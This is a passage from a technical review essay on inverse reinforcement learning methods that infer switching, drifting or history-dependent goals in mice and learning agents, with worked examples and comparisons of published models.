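A switch can happen at any point in a recording, so trips no longer need to be alike. Jha and colleagues fitted the model to each of the ten thirsty mice separately, using about 15,000 seconds of behaviour per mouse on average. They excluded the first 20 minutes, when the mice were learning their way around. They also assumed that modes tend to persist and that neighbouring locations have similar rewards.

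Three modes were usually enough to predict the held-out part of an animal's record. Every mouse had a water-seeking mode, which it was in about 30–40% of the time. The other two modes rewarded different parts of the maze, and Jha and colleagues interpret both as exploration. Five mice used all three modes about equally, while the other five rarely used the third. In the paper's example from the first group, a mode lasted about 14 to 20 seconds on average.

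This is better evidence for changing rewards than the pooled trips, because differences between mice can't explain why one mouse needs several reward maps. But the hidden mode still changes independently of where the mouse is or what it has just done, although a thirsty mouse presumably has more reason to change its goal at the port than halfway there.

### Switches that depend on place, rewards that depend on history

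*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds both kinds of dependence in a method called SWIRL. The probability of the next mode, $P(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, s_t)$, depends on the animal's location as well as its current mode. Within each mode, the reward and the policy can depend on the last $L$ locations. The reward for arriving somewhere can then differ from the reward for staying there, which removes the rule about dead ends.

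They compare four versions, which show the effect of each addition:

| Version | Chance of a switch depends on | Reward depends on |
|---|---|---|
| I-1 | Current mode | Current location |
| I-2 | Current mode | Current and previous location |
| S-1 | Current mode and location | Current location |
| S-2 | Current mode and location | Current and previous location |

I-1 stands in for hierarchical inverse Q-learning, and S-1 for the model with locally consistent rewards. Fitting uses the loop described above and solves the soft value recursion for each mode in every round. Fitting takes 50 to 100 rounds, or 15 to 30 minutes on a graphics processor.

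#### A simulated water port

Ke and colleagues first simulated an agent on a 25-cell grid with a home mode and a water mode. In water mode, it received a reward for arriving at the water or leaving it, but not for staying. The agent was more likely to switch to home mode after visiting the water, and back to water mode after returning home. They generated 200 trajectories of 500 steps each and fitted the models to 80% of them.

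All four versions predicted the remaining trajectories better than a single constant reward did. S-1 and S-2 reliably identified which mode the agent was in, while I-1 and I-2 were less accurate and varied more between runs. Only S-2 recovered the rewards accurately. S-1's results show that a model can divide behaviour correctly into modes and still get the rewards wrong.

They also randomly rearranged part of the training data. S-2 stayed accurate when less than 10% of the states and actions were rearranged, and gave reasonable results up to about 30%. This is encouraging for recordings with tracking errors. The experiment doesn't test what happens when the real animal follows a different kind of model, because S-2 had the right structure for the simulated agent.

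#### The labyrinth without selected trips

For the thirsty mice, Ke and colleagues cut the raw record into 238 stretches of 500 points each. These 119,000 points are about 30 times as many decisions as dynamic IRL used, and they include the wandering that the clustering algorithm had left out. The mice learned efficient routes to the water within the first hour, so Ke and colleagues assume that the animals acted optimally for whatever reward they had at the time.

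With three modes, S-2 found a water map, a home map and an explore map. Its water segments usually ended at the port and its home segments near the entrance, although the model's inputs included neither location. The other versions produced many rapid switches and some "water" segments in which the mouse never reached the water.

The explore map shows the effect of history most clearly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reward for a mouse at the port was 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying, while the reward for reaching the port from elsewhere was 0.7. Ke and colleagues connect this to the port's 90-second delay.

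Ke and colleagues used judgement as well as predictive accuracy to choose the model's size. Held-out likelihood levelled off only after four modes, but the fourth split exploration into two similar maps, so the main results use three. Versions that used the last three or four locations also predicted better than S-2, but the researchers kept the shorter history because the longer ones divided the behaviour in nearly the same way.

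#### Mice with no task

The second animal dataset records mice wandering around an empty arena. Software had already divided their movements into short "syllables" such as grooming and sniffing. Ke and colleagues treat the current syllable as the state and the choice of the next one as the action. They used 159 sequences of 300 syllables, drawn from the nine most common types.

Five modes gave the best balance here, and S-1 predicted best. Using the previous syllable as well made predictions worse, possibly because the researchers had merged repeated syllables and dropped rare ones, so the time back to the previous syllable could vary widely. Modes that reward pausing became more common later in the recordings, which agrees with earlier findings that the mice slow down.

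In two of the five modes, the inferred reward correlated with average recorded dopamine levels at 0.40 and 0.48. These correlations are higher than the roughly 0.3 in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but they are the highest of five values. The correlations also depend on which of many equivalent rewards the method returned.

*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also analysed 159 sequences from this experiment, but it explains their variability by letting the reward for the same transition between syllables vary at random. In this model, the mouse's dopamine can fluctuate without a change in its goal.

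SWIRL also predicted the next syllable better than the autoregressive hidden Markov model, a standard tool which divides behaviour into modes without using rewards. Ke and colleagues conclude that learning rewards helps explain the behaviour. This is doubtful, because the rewards here depend on actions and, by Cao and colleagues' result, can reproduce any policy that gives every action some probability. I-1 and the hidden Markov model have the same kind of switches, and in both, a mode can have any set of transition probabilities. Given the same modes, they could make identical predictions, so I-1's advantage probably comes from how the researchers fitted the two models.

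### Are the changes sudden or gradual?

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* argues that animals' intentions change in steps, because hierarchical inverse Q-learning, which models intentions as switching, predicts behaviour better than dynamic IRL does. In one test, a simulated agent sets out for a destination and, each time it hits a barrier, has a 30% chance of switching between pressing on and giving up. Hierarchical inverse Q-learning did better than dynamic IRL on this test and on the selected trips in the labyrinth. Letting dynamic IRL's weights change faster made little difference.

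However, the switching method did better in the simulation even when both methods had only one intention, so some of its advantage does not come from switching. The paper attributes this to computing rewards by solving a set of linear equations exactly instead of approaching the solution gradually. Another likely reason is that its rewards can depend on actions, which lets a single intention reproduce any fixed policy. Dynamic IRL can't do this because its rewards depend only on location. A fair comparison of switching and drift would use the same kind of reward in both methods.

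The selected trips can't settle the question either, because pooling can make abrupt changes look gradual. Records of single animals are more informative, but a model that allows only switches will describe even a slow change as a switch. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), including members of the SWIRL team, have since built a model that describes behaviour as a mixture of basic patterns whose proportions change continuously. In *Learning Task-Agnostic Motifs to Capture the Continuous Nature of Animal Behavior*, they argue that dividing behaviour into discrete pieces oversimplifies it. They tested their model on the labyrinth too.

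#### A longer memory

Some causes of switching build up slowly. An animal may give up after several failures, even if no single failure would have been enough. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* handles this with a small recurrent neural network, which updates a summary of the past at each step and uses it to estimate the probability of each mode.

In a simulated test of the new method, PRISM, an agent's chance of switching grows by 15 percentage points with each barrier it meets, up to 90%, and returns to zero after a switch. PRISM predicted held-out behaviour slightly better than hierarchical inverse Q-learning, and its estimated modes followed the agent's hidden count of barriers. When applied to robot arms under human control, PRISM divided the movements into approaching, grasping, carrying and idling without being given these categories.

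On the same 238 stretches of labyrinth data, PRISM scored −0.65 on held-out behaviour and SWIRL scored −0.73. If these are natural log probabilities per choice, PRISM gave the mouse's actual choice a typical probability of 52%, and SWIRL gave it 48%. PRISM's network takes the mouse's current action as an input, and its output then helps to calculate the probability of that same action. If the published score was calculated this way, PRISM had an advantage over SWIRL, whose score uses a mode estimated only from earlier steps.

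### One framework for both kinds of change

*Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior* (Jha, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that represents an animal's objectives as internal rewards, which can either switch over time or change gradually with experience. With this framework, researchers no longer have to commit to one family of methods. It applies to freely moving animals as well as structured tasks.

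They applied the switching form to mice hunting crickets. A small set of objectives described the hunts, and the mice switched between these objectives within a single trial. A cricket runs away, so a mouse may need to do different things at different points in the hunt. The dataset therefore usefully complements the labyrinth, where the water and the nest never move.

The gradual form of the framework inferred how mice's internal rewards changed as they learned a labyrinth with cues. Dynamic IRL had mostly left out behaviour from early in learning, and including it raises the question of whether the animals' wants changed or only their knowledge of the maze.

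Jha and colleagues tested the models on both datasets by predicting held-out actions and by generating long stretches of new behaviour, which reproduced key features of the animals' performance. The second test is more demanding in one respect, because errors can accumulate over a long sequence. A small mistake about when the animal changes its objective can take the simulated mouse somewhere a real one would never go. Errors don't accumulate when a model predicts one action at a time, because each prediction starts from the animal's true situation.

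### What held-out likelihood can show

A model with more modes will usually fit its training data better, but it will predict new data better only if the extra modes capture a pattern that recurs. The results for single mice are persuasive because they come from held-out behaviour. When three reward maps predict an animal's held-out behaviour better than one, the animal's policy very probably varies in a regular way, and a single location-only reward can't account for that variation.

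However, the score depends on the reward only through the policy. In models where the reward depends on actions, potential shaping leaves every mode's policy unchanged, so all shaped versions of a reward get the same score. For example, the two opposite-looking rewards for the two rooms would get the same score on any possible recording from those rooms.

Location-only rewards avoid this problem only if the observer knows the discount factor. Write $W(s)$ for $\gamma V(s)$. If the maze is deterministic, the policy depends only on $W$, and the reward is

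$$r(s) = \frac{W(s)}{\gamma} - \log \sum_a \exp W(s'_a),$$

where $s'_a$ is the location that action $a$ leads to. An observer can therefore choose any $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 and find a reward that gives the same policy. In the two rooms, a moment with the water is worth 1.54 more than a moment in the nest if $\gamma$ is 0.9, and 2.31 more if it is 0.6. In a maze, a lower $\gamma$ tends to make places on the way to the port look rewarding in themselves, because a short-sighted mouse would need some other reason to set off. The penalties used in fitting may favour one value of $\gamma$, but behaviour in an unchanged maze can't.

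Jha and colleagues used held-out likelihood to choose $\gamma$ for discrete dynamic IRL from values between 0.6 and 0.9, so the penalties probably influenced their choice. Ke and colleagues used 0.95 and report that 0.7 gave very similar results for the mice in the empty arena, but that doesn't show which value is right.

Held-out recordings also come from the same maze, and usually the same mice, as the data used for fitting, so they can't show whether an inferred reward would predict behaviour after the maze changes. In the simulations by Shehab and colleagues, dynamic IRL did worse than copying the old policy in one of two altered grids.

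Nor do these methods agree on what the thirsty mice want:

| Method | Record used | Goals found |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic IRL | 200 similar trips from several mice | Water, home |
| Discrete dynamic IRL | One long record per mouse | Water, two kinds of exploration |
| SWIRL | 238 unselected stretches | Water, home, exploration |
| PRISM | The same 238 stretches | Water, home, exploration |

Every method recovers a water goal, which is reassuring but unsurprising because the animals were water-deprived. Discrete dynamic IRL does not recover a home goal, and dynamic IRL does not recover exploration. Some of these differences arise because the clustering algorithm removed much of the wandering from the data. Others probably come from the methods' assumptions about switches and nearby locations. The agreement between SWIRL and PRISM is weaker support than it seems, because PRISM used the same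 data, and its three modes were chosen partly to allow a direct comparison.

Finally, the constant rewards that lost these comparisons depended on the mouse's location, and sometimes its action, but not on when it had last drunk. A mouse that always wants water would still leave the dry port after each drink. A model whose rewards depend only on location will need at least two modes to describe this. With those modes, it will predict held-out behaviour better than any constant location-only reward, even though the mouse's reward function never changed.

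Researchers could test this explanation with existing data. The recordings show when each mouse visited the port, so the state could include the number of seconds since its last drink, from 0 to 90. With 127 locations, that makes 11,557 states, fewer than the 16,129 pairs of locations that S-2 nominally uses. If a constant reward over those states predicted the mice's behavior as well as three hidden modes do, researchers would have little reason to think that the mice's goals had switched.

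## Did the goal change, or did the agent learn something?

Suppose a mouse ignores the water port for 29 trips through a maze and begins visiting it on the thirtieth. Its goal may have changed because it became thirsty. Or it may have wanted water all along and either just learned the way to the port, or known the way and just discovered that the port holds water, in which case its goal stayed the same.

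A small model shows why the visits alone can't decide. On each trip the mouse either heads for the port or goes somewhere worth nothing to it. It believes with probability $p$ that the port has water, values a drink at $w$, and knows a route of $n$ steps. If the mouse is soft-optimal, then

$$\log \frac{P(\text{port})}{P(\text{elsewhere})} = \frac{\gamma^n\, p\, w}{\lambda}.$$

If the mouse used to head for the port on 59% of trips and now does so on 80%, the log-odds have quadrupled, from 0.35 to 1.39. A drink may have become four times as valuable, or the mouse may have gone from 20% to 80% sure that the port holds water. With $\gamma = 0.9$, finding a route 13 steps shorter would have the same effect. So would a fall in $\lambda$ to a quarter of its old value, which would mean that the mouse has the same desires and beliefs but acts on them more consistently.

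Methods that fit drifting or switching rewards attribute all of the change in behavior to $w$, so their users usually exclude the trips on which the mice were still learning the labyrinth.

### Watching a beginner improve

*Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) treats an agent's learning as evidence of its goal. In its example, a visitor watches a friend learn a board game that nobody can explain to him, and tries to work out the aim of the game from how her play improves.

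Their learner repeats two steps. It first works out how good each action would be if it carried on with its present policy, $\pi_1$:

$$Q^{\pi_1}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi_1(a'|s')\big[Q^{\pi_1}(s',a') - \lambda \log \pi_1(a'|s')\big].$$

The term with the logarithm is a bonus for varied behaviour. The learner then adopts a new policy that favours the better actions,

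$$\pi_2(a|s) = \frac{\exp\left(Q^{\pi_1}(s,a)/\lambda\right)}{Z(s)},$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This update is called a soft policy improvement, and repeating it leads to the soft-optimal policy.

To run the update backwards, take logarithms, which gives $Q^{\pi_1}(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi_2(a|s) - f(s)$ with $f(s) = -\lambda \log Z(s)$. Substituting this into both sides of the first equation and rearranging gives

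$$r(s,a) + f(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a) f(s') = \lambda \log \pi_2(a|s) + \lambda\gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_1(\cdot|s')\,\|\,\pi_2(\cdot|s')\big).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_1/\pi_2)$ over the actions that $\pi_1$ takes. It measures how much the policy changed. An observer who knows the two policies, the transition probabilities, $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ can compute the right-hand side. The left-hand side is the true reward plus potential shaping.

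In the two-room example, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 1$, the agent first moves at random and then, after one update, heads for the water 80% of the time. The formula gives a reward of −0.02 for each action that leads to the water and −1.41 for each that leads to the nest. This fixed reward explains both the random start and the later preference. An observer who assumed that the agent was soft-optimal throughout could fit the same behavior by concluding that the agent was at first indifferent to water and then came to want it.

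If the reward is fixed, the next update would leave the agent at 80%. A third policy at 95% would refute the learning account, because it would mean that either the reward changed or the agent does not learn in this way. The account in which the goal changes can't be refuted by a third policy, because a reward that is free to change can fit any policy.

But watching an agent learn doesn't remove the old ambiguity about its reward. Jacq and colleagues prove that potential shaping leaves every soft policy improvement unchanged. Two agents that start with the same policy, and whose rewards differ only by shaping, will therefore pass through the same sequence of policies. The observer can infer the reward before the agent becomes an expert, but can't infer it more precisely.

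In a small grid with exactly known policies, the method worked as the theorem predicts. The learner had improved its score from −19.7 to 0.72, and an agent trained on the inferred reward reached the maximum of 5.68. Jacq and colleagues then tested the observer with only 1,000 recorded actions per update, a wrong value of $\lambda$ and learners that used other rules. On average, the observer still did better than the learner in three cases out of four, and slightly worse when the learner used Q-learning, a standard method that adjusts action values after each step. The observer also overtook the learner in three out of four simulated robot tasks, but in the fourth, which used a hopping robot, it ended up worse than the learner's first policy. These scores measure how useful the inferred reward is in the original environment, so a reward could score well without being the learner's actual reward.

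### Learners that follow a gradient

Many learning programs don't evaluate every action before they change. They nudge the parameters of their policy in whichever direction raises expected reward fastest. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, assume a learner of this kind and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. If $\theta_t$ stands for the policy parameters, $\psi(\theta_t)$ for the discounted total of each feature that the policy collects, and $\omega$ for the weights, the learner's update is

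$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha_t\, \nabla\psi(\theta_t)\, \omega,$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate. The matrix $\nabla\psi(\theta_t)$ shows how each feature total would respond to each parameter. The only unknown on the right is $\omega$, and it enters linearly, so the observer can find it by ordinary least squares:

$$\hat\omega = \Big(\sum_t \alpha_t^2\, \nabla\psi_t^{\top} \nabla\psi_t\Big)^{-1} \sum_t \alpha_t\, \nabla\psi_t^{\top} (\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t).$$

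With enough parameters, a single update can determine all the weights. But real observers see only actions, so Ramponi and colleagues first estimate each $\theta_t$ from the recorded behaviour, then alternate between estimating the learning rates and the weights. Part of their error bound shrinks only with more recordings from each stage of learning, not with more observed updates, although this part made little difference in their experiments.

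Only the product of the learning rate $\alpha_t$ and the reward weights $\omega$ affects the update, so an observer can't distinguish an agent that suddenly cares twice as much about everything from one that has started to learn twice as fast. A change in the balance between features is easier to detect. An observer could fit the weights separately to early and late updates and compare them, though Ramponi and colleagues assume throughout that the weights stay the same.

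They compared their method with that of Jacq and colleagues on a grid with five kinds of terrain and four kinds of learner. Their method recovered the reward weights even when the learner didn't follow a gradient, while the older method failed on the gradient learner. Their method also succeeded with the hopping robot. But in that test they supplied two features, distance moved and effort, so their method had to find only two weights, while the older one had to fit a neural network.

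In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024) fit the reward with a neural network instead of requiring known features. "Non-stationary" describes the policy, and the reward stays fixed. They assume the agent uses REINFORCE, a simple gradient rule that makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed, and that the observer knows the agent's learning rate. REINFORCE normally credits an action with all later reward. Their version counts only the reward for the next state, which makes the reward easier to infer but describes a very short-sighted learner.

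The agent's policy shifts after every trajectory, so the observer never sees enough of any one policy. Sivakumar and colleagues therefore pool consecutive trajectories and treat each bundle as the work of one policy. If consecutive policies differ by at most $\epsilon$, any two policies in a bundle of $B$ trajectories differ by at most $D = (B-1)\epsilon$. When each trajectory has $T$ steps, the expected squared error in the estimated policy is with high probability at most

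$$2D^2 + \frac{4\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,D + \frac{4}{BT}\ln\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies and $\delta$ sets the confidence level. Larger bundles shrink the last term and increase the other two. On a 49-cell grid, with 5,000 trajectories in bundles of 15, the inferred reward trained a new agent to the same score as the true reward did, about 57.5. The first 750 trajectories were enough to show its rough shape. The guarantee played little part in this success. With their discount factor of 0.999, the second term alone exceeds 1, the largest possible squared error, unless consecutive policies differ by less than about 0.002 percentage points.

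### How little can the observer assume?

Each of these methods needs a specific learning rule. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study the case where the observer knows only that the agent is getting better. They call a learner "no-regret" if the average reward it loses, compared with the best fixed choice, shrinks to zero over time.

An observer can easily learn what such an agent likes best. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the observer always guesses that the agent's latest action is the best one, the observer's total regret is at most 1 more than the agent's. But the observer may not be able to learn more than this. Suppose the agent always takes the first action. It has no regret if only that action is rewarding, and none if all actions are equally rewarding. Any prediction about the other actions' rewards will be badly wrong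 in at least one of these cases, and watching the agent for longer won't help.

The observer can do better if the agent also takes inferior actions, at rates that reflect how much worse they are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues model a learner that is soft-optimal for its current estimate of the rewards, with estimates that approach the truth. Once the overall level of the rewards is fixed by convention, the observer can estimate them by counting the agent's actions, with an average error that shrinks to zero. When actions affect later states, the guarantee covers only the values of actions, so the rewards remain ambiguous up to potential shaping. The result also requires the agent's estimates to converge on one true reward, so it doesn't apply to a goal that keeps changing.

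### When the reward jumps during learning

Krishnamurthy and Yin (2021), in *Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms*, do let the reward change. Their observer watches many gradient learners that start from random points, and sees their parameters after every update. The difference between successive parameter settings gives a noisy estimate of the slope of expected reward at that point. The observer's algorithm moves randomly through the parameter space with a bias toward higher reward, and gives most weight to slopes measured near its current position. Let $R(\theta)$ be the total reward that a policy with parameters $\theta$ would earn. In the long run, the algorithm visits each $\theta$ with a frequency proportional to $\exp(\beta R(\theta))$, where $\beta$ is a scale factor, so a record of its visits gives a map of $R$.

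This setting lets us separate a learner's skill from its goals. Its parameters show how it behaves now, and the direction in which they change next shows what it is trying to improve. If two learners with the same parameters systematically move in different directions, they have different goals.

Krishnamurthy and Yin then let $R$ jump at random among a fixed set of functions, and find that the outcome depends on how often it jumps relative to the speed of the observer's algorithm:

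- If jumps are much rarer than the algorithm's adjustments, the observer is in effect studying a constant reward.
- If the two speeds are similar, the algorithm keeps changing course as the reward does. The theorem describes this motion but doesn't bound how far the estimate lags behind.
- If jumps are much more frequent, the observer recovers an average of all the reward functions, weighted by how often each is in force. No learner may ever have had that average as its goal.

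The jumps must also be independent of what the learners do. A mouse that stops wanting water because it has just drunk breaks this condition.

| Method | How the agent learns | Can the reward change? |
|---|---|---|
| Jacq and colleagues | Soft policy improvement | No |
| Ramponi and colleagues | Gradient steps, known features | No |
| Sivakumar and colleagues | REINFORCE, known learning rate | No |
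| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | No regret, or soft-optimal for improving estimates | No |
| Krishnamurthy and Yin | Gradient steps, parameters visible | Yes, by random jumps |

### How animals update their behaviour

Studies of real animals suggest that it is risky to assume that agents learn by simple gradient rules. *Inferring learning rules from animal decision-making* reverses the problem of IRL from a learner by inferring the rule by which rats and mice change their policies from trial to trial as they learn perceptual tasks. Plain REINFORCE accounted for only 30% of the policy updates of mice on one standard task. Adding baselines, which are levels that a reward must exceed to strengthen an action, raised this to 92%. The best-fitting updates did not point in the direction that maximises expected reward.

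Geadah (2025) found in *Inferring single-animal learning objectives in mice decision-making* that terms for forgetting also improve the description of how mice learn. Forgetting could easily mislead an observer who assumes that every update is an improvement. If a mouse slips back towards random turns overnight, a method that models learning only as gradient steps would have to infer a reward for turning at random.

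### What the agent believes

A mouse that knows every corridor may still be wrong about what is at the end of one. In the model at the start of this section, belief and reward enter only as the product $p\,w$, so separating them takes new evidence as well as a stretch of steady behaviour. A mouse that heads for the port on 80% of trips might be 80% sure of finding water, or it might be 20% sure and value water four times as much. Suppose it then finds water, becomes certain of it, and stays just as thirsty. The confident mouse would go to the port on 85% of later trips and the doubtful one on 99.9%. In practice a drink also reduces thirst, so belief and reward change at the same time.

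Inverse rational control infers rewards and beliefs together. In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) assume that an animal may have a mistaken model of the world but chooses the best actions according to that model. They call such behaviour "rational but not optimal". They test the method on a virtual reality task of catching fireflies. A target blinks briefly on the ground, and the agent has to steer to where it was and stop, judging its own movement from the flow of the ground texture.

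The method has two stages. Kwon and colleagues first train a neural network to act well for every setting of a list of parameters $\theta$, which covers the rewards, the noise in the agent's senses and how the agent thinks the world works. They then search for the setting that best explains a recorded path. The experimenter can't see what the agent sensed, so the method draws many possible sequences of observations $o$ and works out the belief $b$ that each would have produced. It repeatedly chooses the $\theta$ that maximises

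$$\sum_{l}\sum_{t} \Big(\log O(o_t^{(l)}|s_t;\theta) + \log \pi(a_t|b_t^{(l)};\theta)\Big),$$

where $l$ numbers the sampled sequences and $O$ is the probability of an observation. In words, the agent should have been likely to sense those things, and likely to act as it did given what it sensed.

The estimates closely matched the true parameters of simulated agents. Those agents came from the family of models that the method searches, so the test doesn't show how well it would work on an animal that plans badly. The agent's belief about its position changes constantly during a trial, but its rewards and its assumptions about how the world works stay fixed. Inverse rational control can therefore identify a mouse that is wrong about the port, but it would need an added learning rule to follow a mouse that discovers its mistake.

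*Inverse Contextual Bandits* (2021) does model changing beliefs, in a simpler setting. In a contextual bandit problem, the agent sees a situation, chooses an action and gets a reward, and its choice doesn't affect which situation comes next. A doctor who sees a series of unrelated patients is roughly in this position. The agent doesn't know how rewarding each action is, so it acts on estimates that it revises with experience. The observer tries to reconstruct the history of those estimates. A time-varying reward model could describe the same record, but the interpretation would be different, because here the doctor's goal stays the same while her beliefs about how to achieve it change.

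The method has two versions, one that assumes the agent learns by Bayes' rule and a more flexible one that doesn't. On simulated agents, the Bayesian version had error scores between 0.01 and 0.05, compared with 0.35 to 0.44 for fitting a separate reward at every time step. The Bayesian version was often only slightly better than fitting a single constant reward, with an error of 0.024 against 0.025 for one type of learner. For agents whose beliefs changed in steps, the flexible version roughly halved the Bayesian version's error, from 0.054 to 0.029.

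### Planner and reward

So far the observer has known how the agent turns rewards and beliefs into actions. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann asked, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, whether an observer could infer this process as well as the reward. They call the process a planner, meaning any rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The observer knows the policy and looks for a planner and a reward function that together produce it.

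Far too many pairs of planner and reward produce the observed policy, because for any reward there is some planner that turns it into that policy. Three pairs are especially simple. In the first, the reward is zero and the planner produces the observed policy regardless of the reward. In the second, the reward is 1 for whatever the agent actually does, and the planner takes the most rewarding action at each moment. In the third, the reward is −1 for whatever the agent actually does, and the planner takes the least rewarding action at each moment.

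One might hope that simplicity would rule these out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of something by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue as follows:

1. Any pair that fits can be turned into a program for the policy, by running the planner on the reward. The pair can't therefore be much simpler than the policy.
2. Any program for the policy can be turned into one of the three odd pairs by adding a few fixed lines of code. Those pairs are therefore barely more complex than the policy.
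3. So the odd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits.

The true pair may well be more complex, because it contains information that the policy lacks, namely which of the agent's actions were mistakes.

The argument also applies to change over time. The mouse's behavior through its thirtieth trip fits either a constant desire for water and a planner that didn't act on it for the first 29 trips, or a constant planner and a desire that has just appeared. Knowing what the mouse would do in every possible maze wouldn't help, because a policy covering all of those mazes can be split into a planner and a desire in the same ways.

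One could object that "about as simple" allows for a constant difference in length, and that a few lines of code might be enough to favour the right pair. This objection has some force for the planner that ignores its reward, but little for the reversed pair, which differs from an ordinary one by two minus signs.

Simplicity serves physics well, even though a physicist can trade laws of nature against initial conditions in similar ways. The argument doesn't conflict with this, because a physicist can treat two theories that always make the same predictions as equivalent. Someone who wants to help the mouse can't treat the two pairs as equivalent, because helping means giving it water under one pair and keeping water away under the reversed pair.

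Armstrong and Mindermann argue that observers need "normative assumptions", which define what counts as a mistake and can't come from behaviour alone. A simple assumption such as soft-optimality qualifies, because it fixes the planner completely. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data, but they still needed either some tasks with known rewards or the assumption that the agent was close to optimal. Learning the planner gave better rewards than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network that stood in for the planner introduced errors that outweighed this benefit.

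I think the most promising reply is to question the premise that behaviour is the only evidence. Two pairs with the same policy can involve quite different computations, and an observer who could look inside the agent might find it carrying out one of them. That observer would still need an account of which part of the agent's internal workings counts as the reward.

### Preferences that reverse with time

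Discounting is one part of planning that can make an agent's goal seem to change even when the agent has learned nothing. An exponential discounter reduces a reward's value by the same proportion for each extra step of delay, so its preference between two rewards that arrive at fixed times never reverses as they approach. Behavioural scientists often find that people and animals discount hyperbolically, for example by dividing a reward by one plus the delay, which can cause such reversals.

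Suppose a mouse can have a crumb worth 5 in five steps or a drink worth 10 in eight, and it divides each reward by one plus the number of steps away. At first the crumb's discounted value is $5/6 \approx 0.83$ and the drink's is $10/9 \approx 1.11$, so the mouse sets off for the drink. Five steps later, the crumb is within reach and has a value of 5, while the drink is still three steps away and has a value of $10/4 = 2.5$, so the mouse takes the crumb. An exponential discounter with $\gamma = 0.9$ would prefer the drink at both points. An observer who assumed exponential discounting would therefore conclude that the mouse first wanted the drink and then the crumb, although its reward function never changed.

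Such a mouse's behaviour also depends on whether it foresees the reversal. A naive planner takes the route past the crumb and gives in. A sophisticated one predicts that it would give in, and might take a longer route to avoid the crumb. A resolute one sticks to its first plan. Skalse and Abate (2024) analyse all three types under non-exponential discounting and prove that IRL generally can't learn enough about the reward to identify the right optimal policy, even if the observer knows how the agent discounts.

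### When the model of the agent is wrong

Skalse and Abate also ask how much harm a wrong model of the agent does. Some errors in the model, such as the wrong value of $\lambda$, are harmless. Many more are harmless if the observer uses the Boltzmann-rational model and only wants to know which policy is best. This model resembles the soft-optimal model but bases the odds of each action on what that action would be worth if the agent behaved optimally from then on. It identifies the best policy for any agent that takes the best action most often in every state, however the agent distributes its mistakes. A mouse that has nearly learned the maze might meet this condition, but one that still takes the wrong turn more often than the right one does not.

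Mistakes about the discount factor or the transition probabilities are much more serious. Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error in either can, in the worst case, produce a reward that ranks policies almost as wrongly as possible. With a soft-optimal agent, a true discount factor of $\gamma$ and an assumed one of $\gamma'$, the inferred reward contains the error

$$(\gamma - \gamma') \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\, v(s'),$$

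where $v$ is the observer's arbitrary choice of value function. However close the two discount factors are, a large enough $v$ makes the error large. Limiting the size of the rewards would contain the damage, as it does when the environment changes.

An agent's false beliefs can cause the same problem, because the observer's model uses the real transition probabilities while the agent plans with the ones it believes. If the agent in the two rooms wanted the nest but had the doors confused, it would keep walking towards the water, and the observer would infer that it wanted the water. That agent would notice its mistake within a step or two, but a mouse that wrongly thinks the port is empty may not go back to check for hours.

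### Evidence that would separate the readings

What the mouse did before its thirtieth trip may be enough to rule out some explanations:

| Explanation | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| It became thirsty | It had drunk at the port before and knew the way | It drinks more wherever it finds water, and loses interest once it has had enough |
| It learned the way | It set out towards the port but took wrong turns | It also reaches nearby places more directly |
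| It discovered the water | It had never found water there | Visits rise sharply after the first drink |
| It discounts hyperbolically | It changed course near other small rewards | Reversals depend on distance, not on thirst |

None of these signs is conclusive, and several explanations may be true at once. For example, a mouse that gets thirstier explores more, so it is more likely to discover the port.

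General tests for a stable goal are less useful here. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) sets out Afriat's theorem, which reduces the revealed-preference test for stable tastes to checking whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution. But a shopper can fail this test either because their tastes have changed or because they tried an unfamiliar cheese, liked it and started buying it.

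Observers can also record behaviour that depends more on belief than on reward. Rothkopf and Hayhoe (2025) describe studies of people walking over rough ground in *Computational elements of natural vision*. Walkers mostly look into the distance on flat ground, but as the path gets rougher they look at the ground close to them, slow down and take shorter steps, which suggests that they are less sure where to put their feet. They also take longer routes to avoid changes in height, and the length of the detour they will accept depends on their leg length. The route reflects the walker's reward, and gaze helps to show the uncertainty behind the choice.

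Rothkopf and Hayhoe recommend laboratory tasks that keep this natural structure but let the experimenter control what the person can see and the penalty for each action, and then use inverse models to estimate the rest. An experimenter could control the mouse's thirst directly by giving it water before a trip.

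## What if the goal is one the observer never thought of?

An experimenter who controls a mouse's thirst has already guessed that the mouse may want water. Every IRL method depends on guesses like this, because it searches a space of possible rewards that someone has defined. If the agent forms a goal outside that space, the method still returns whichever reward in the space best imitates that goal.

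### The warm water port

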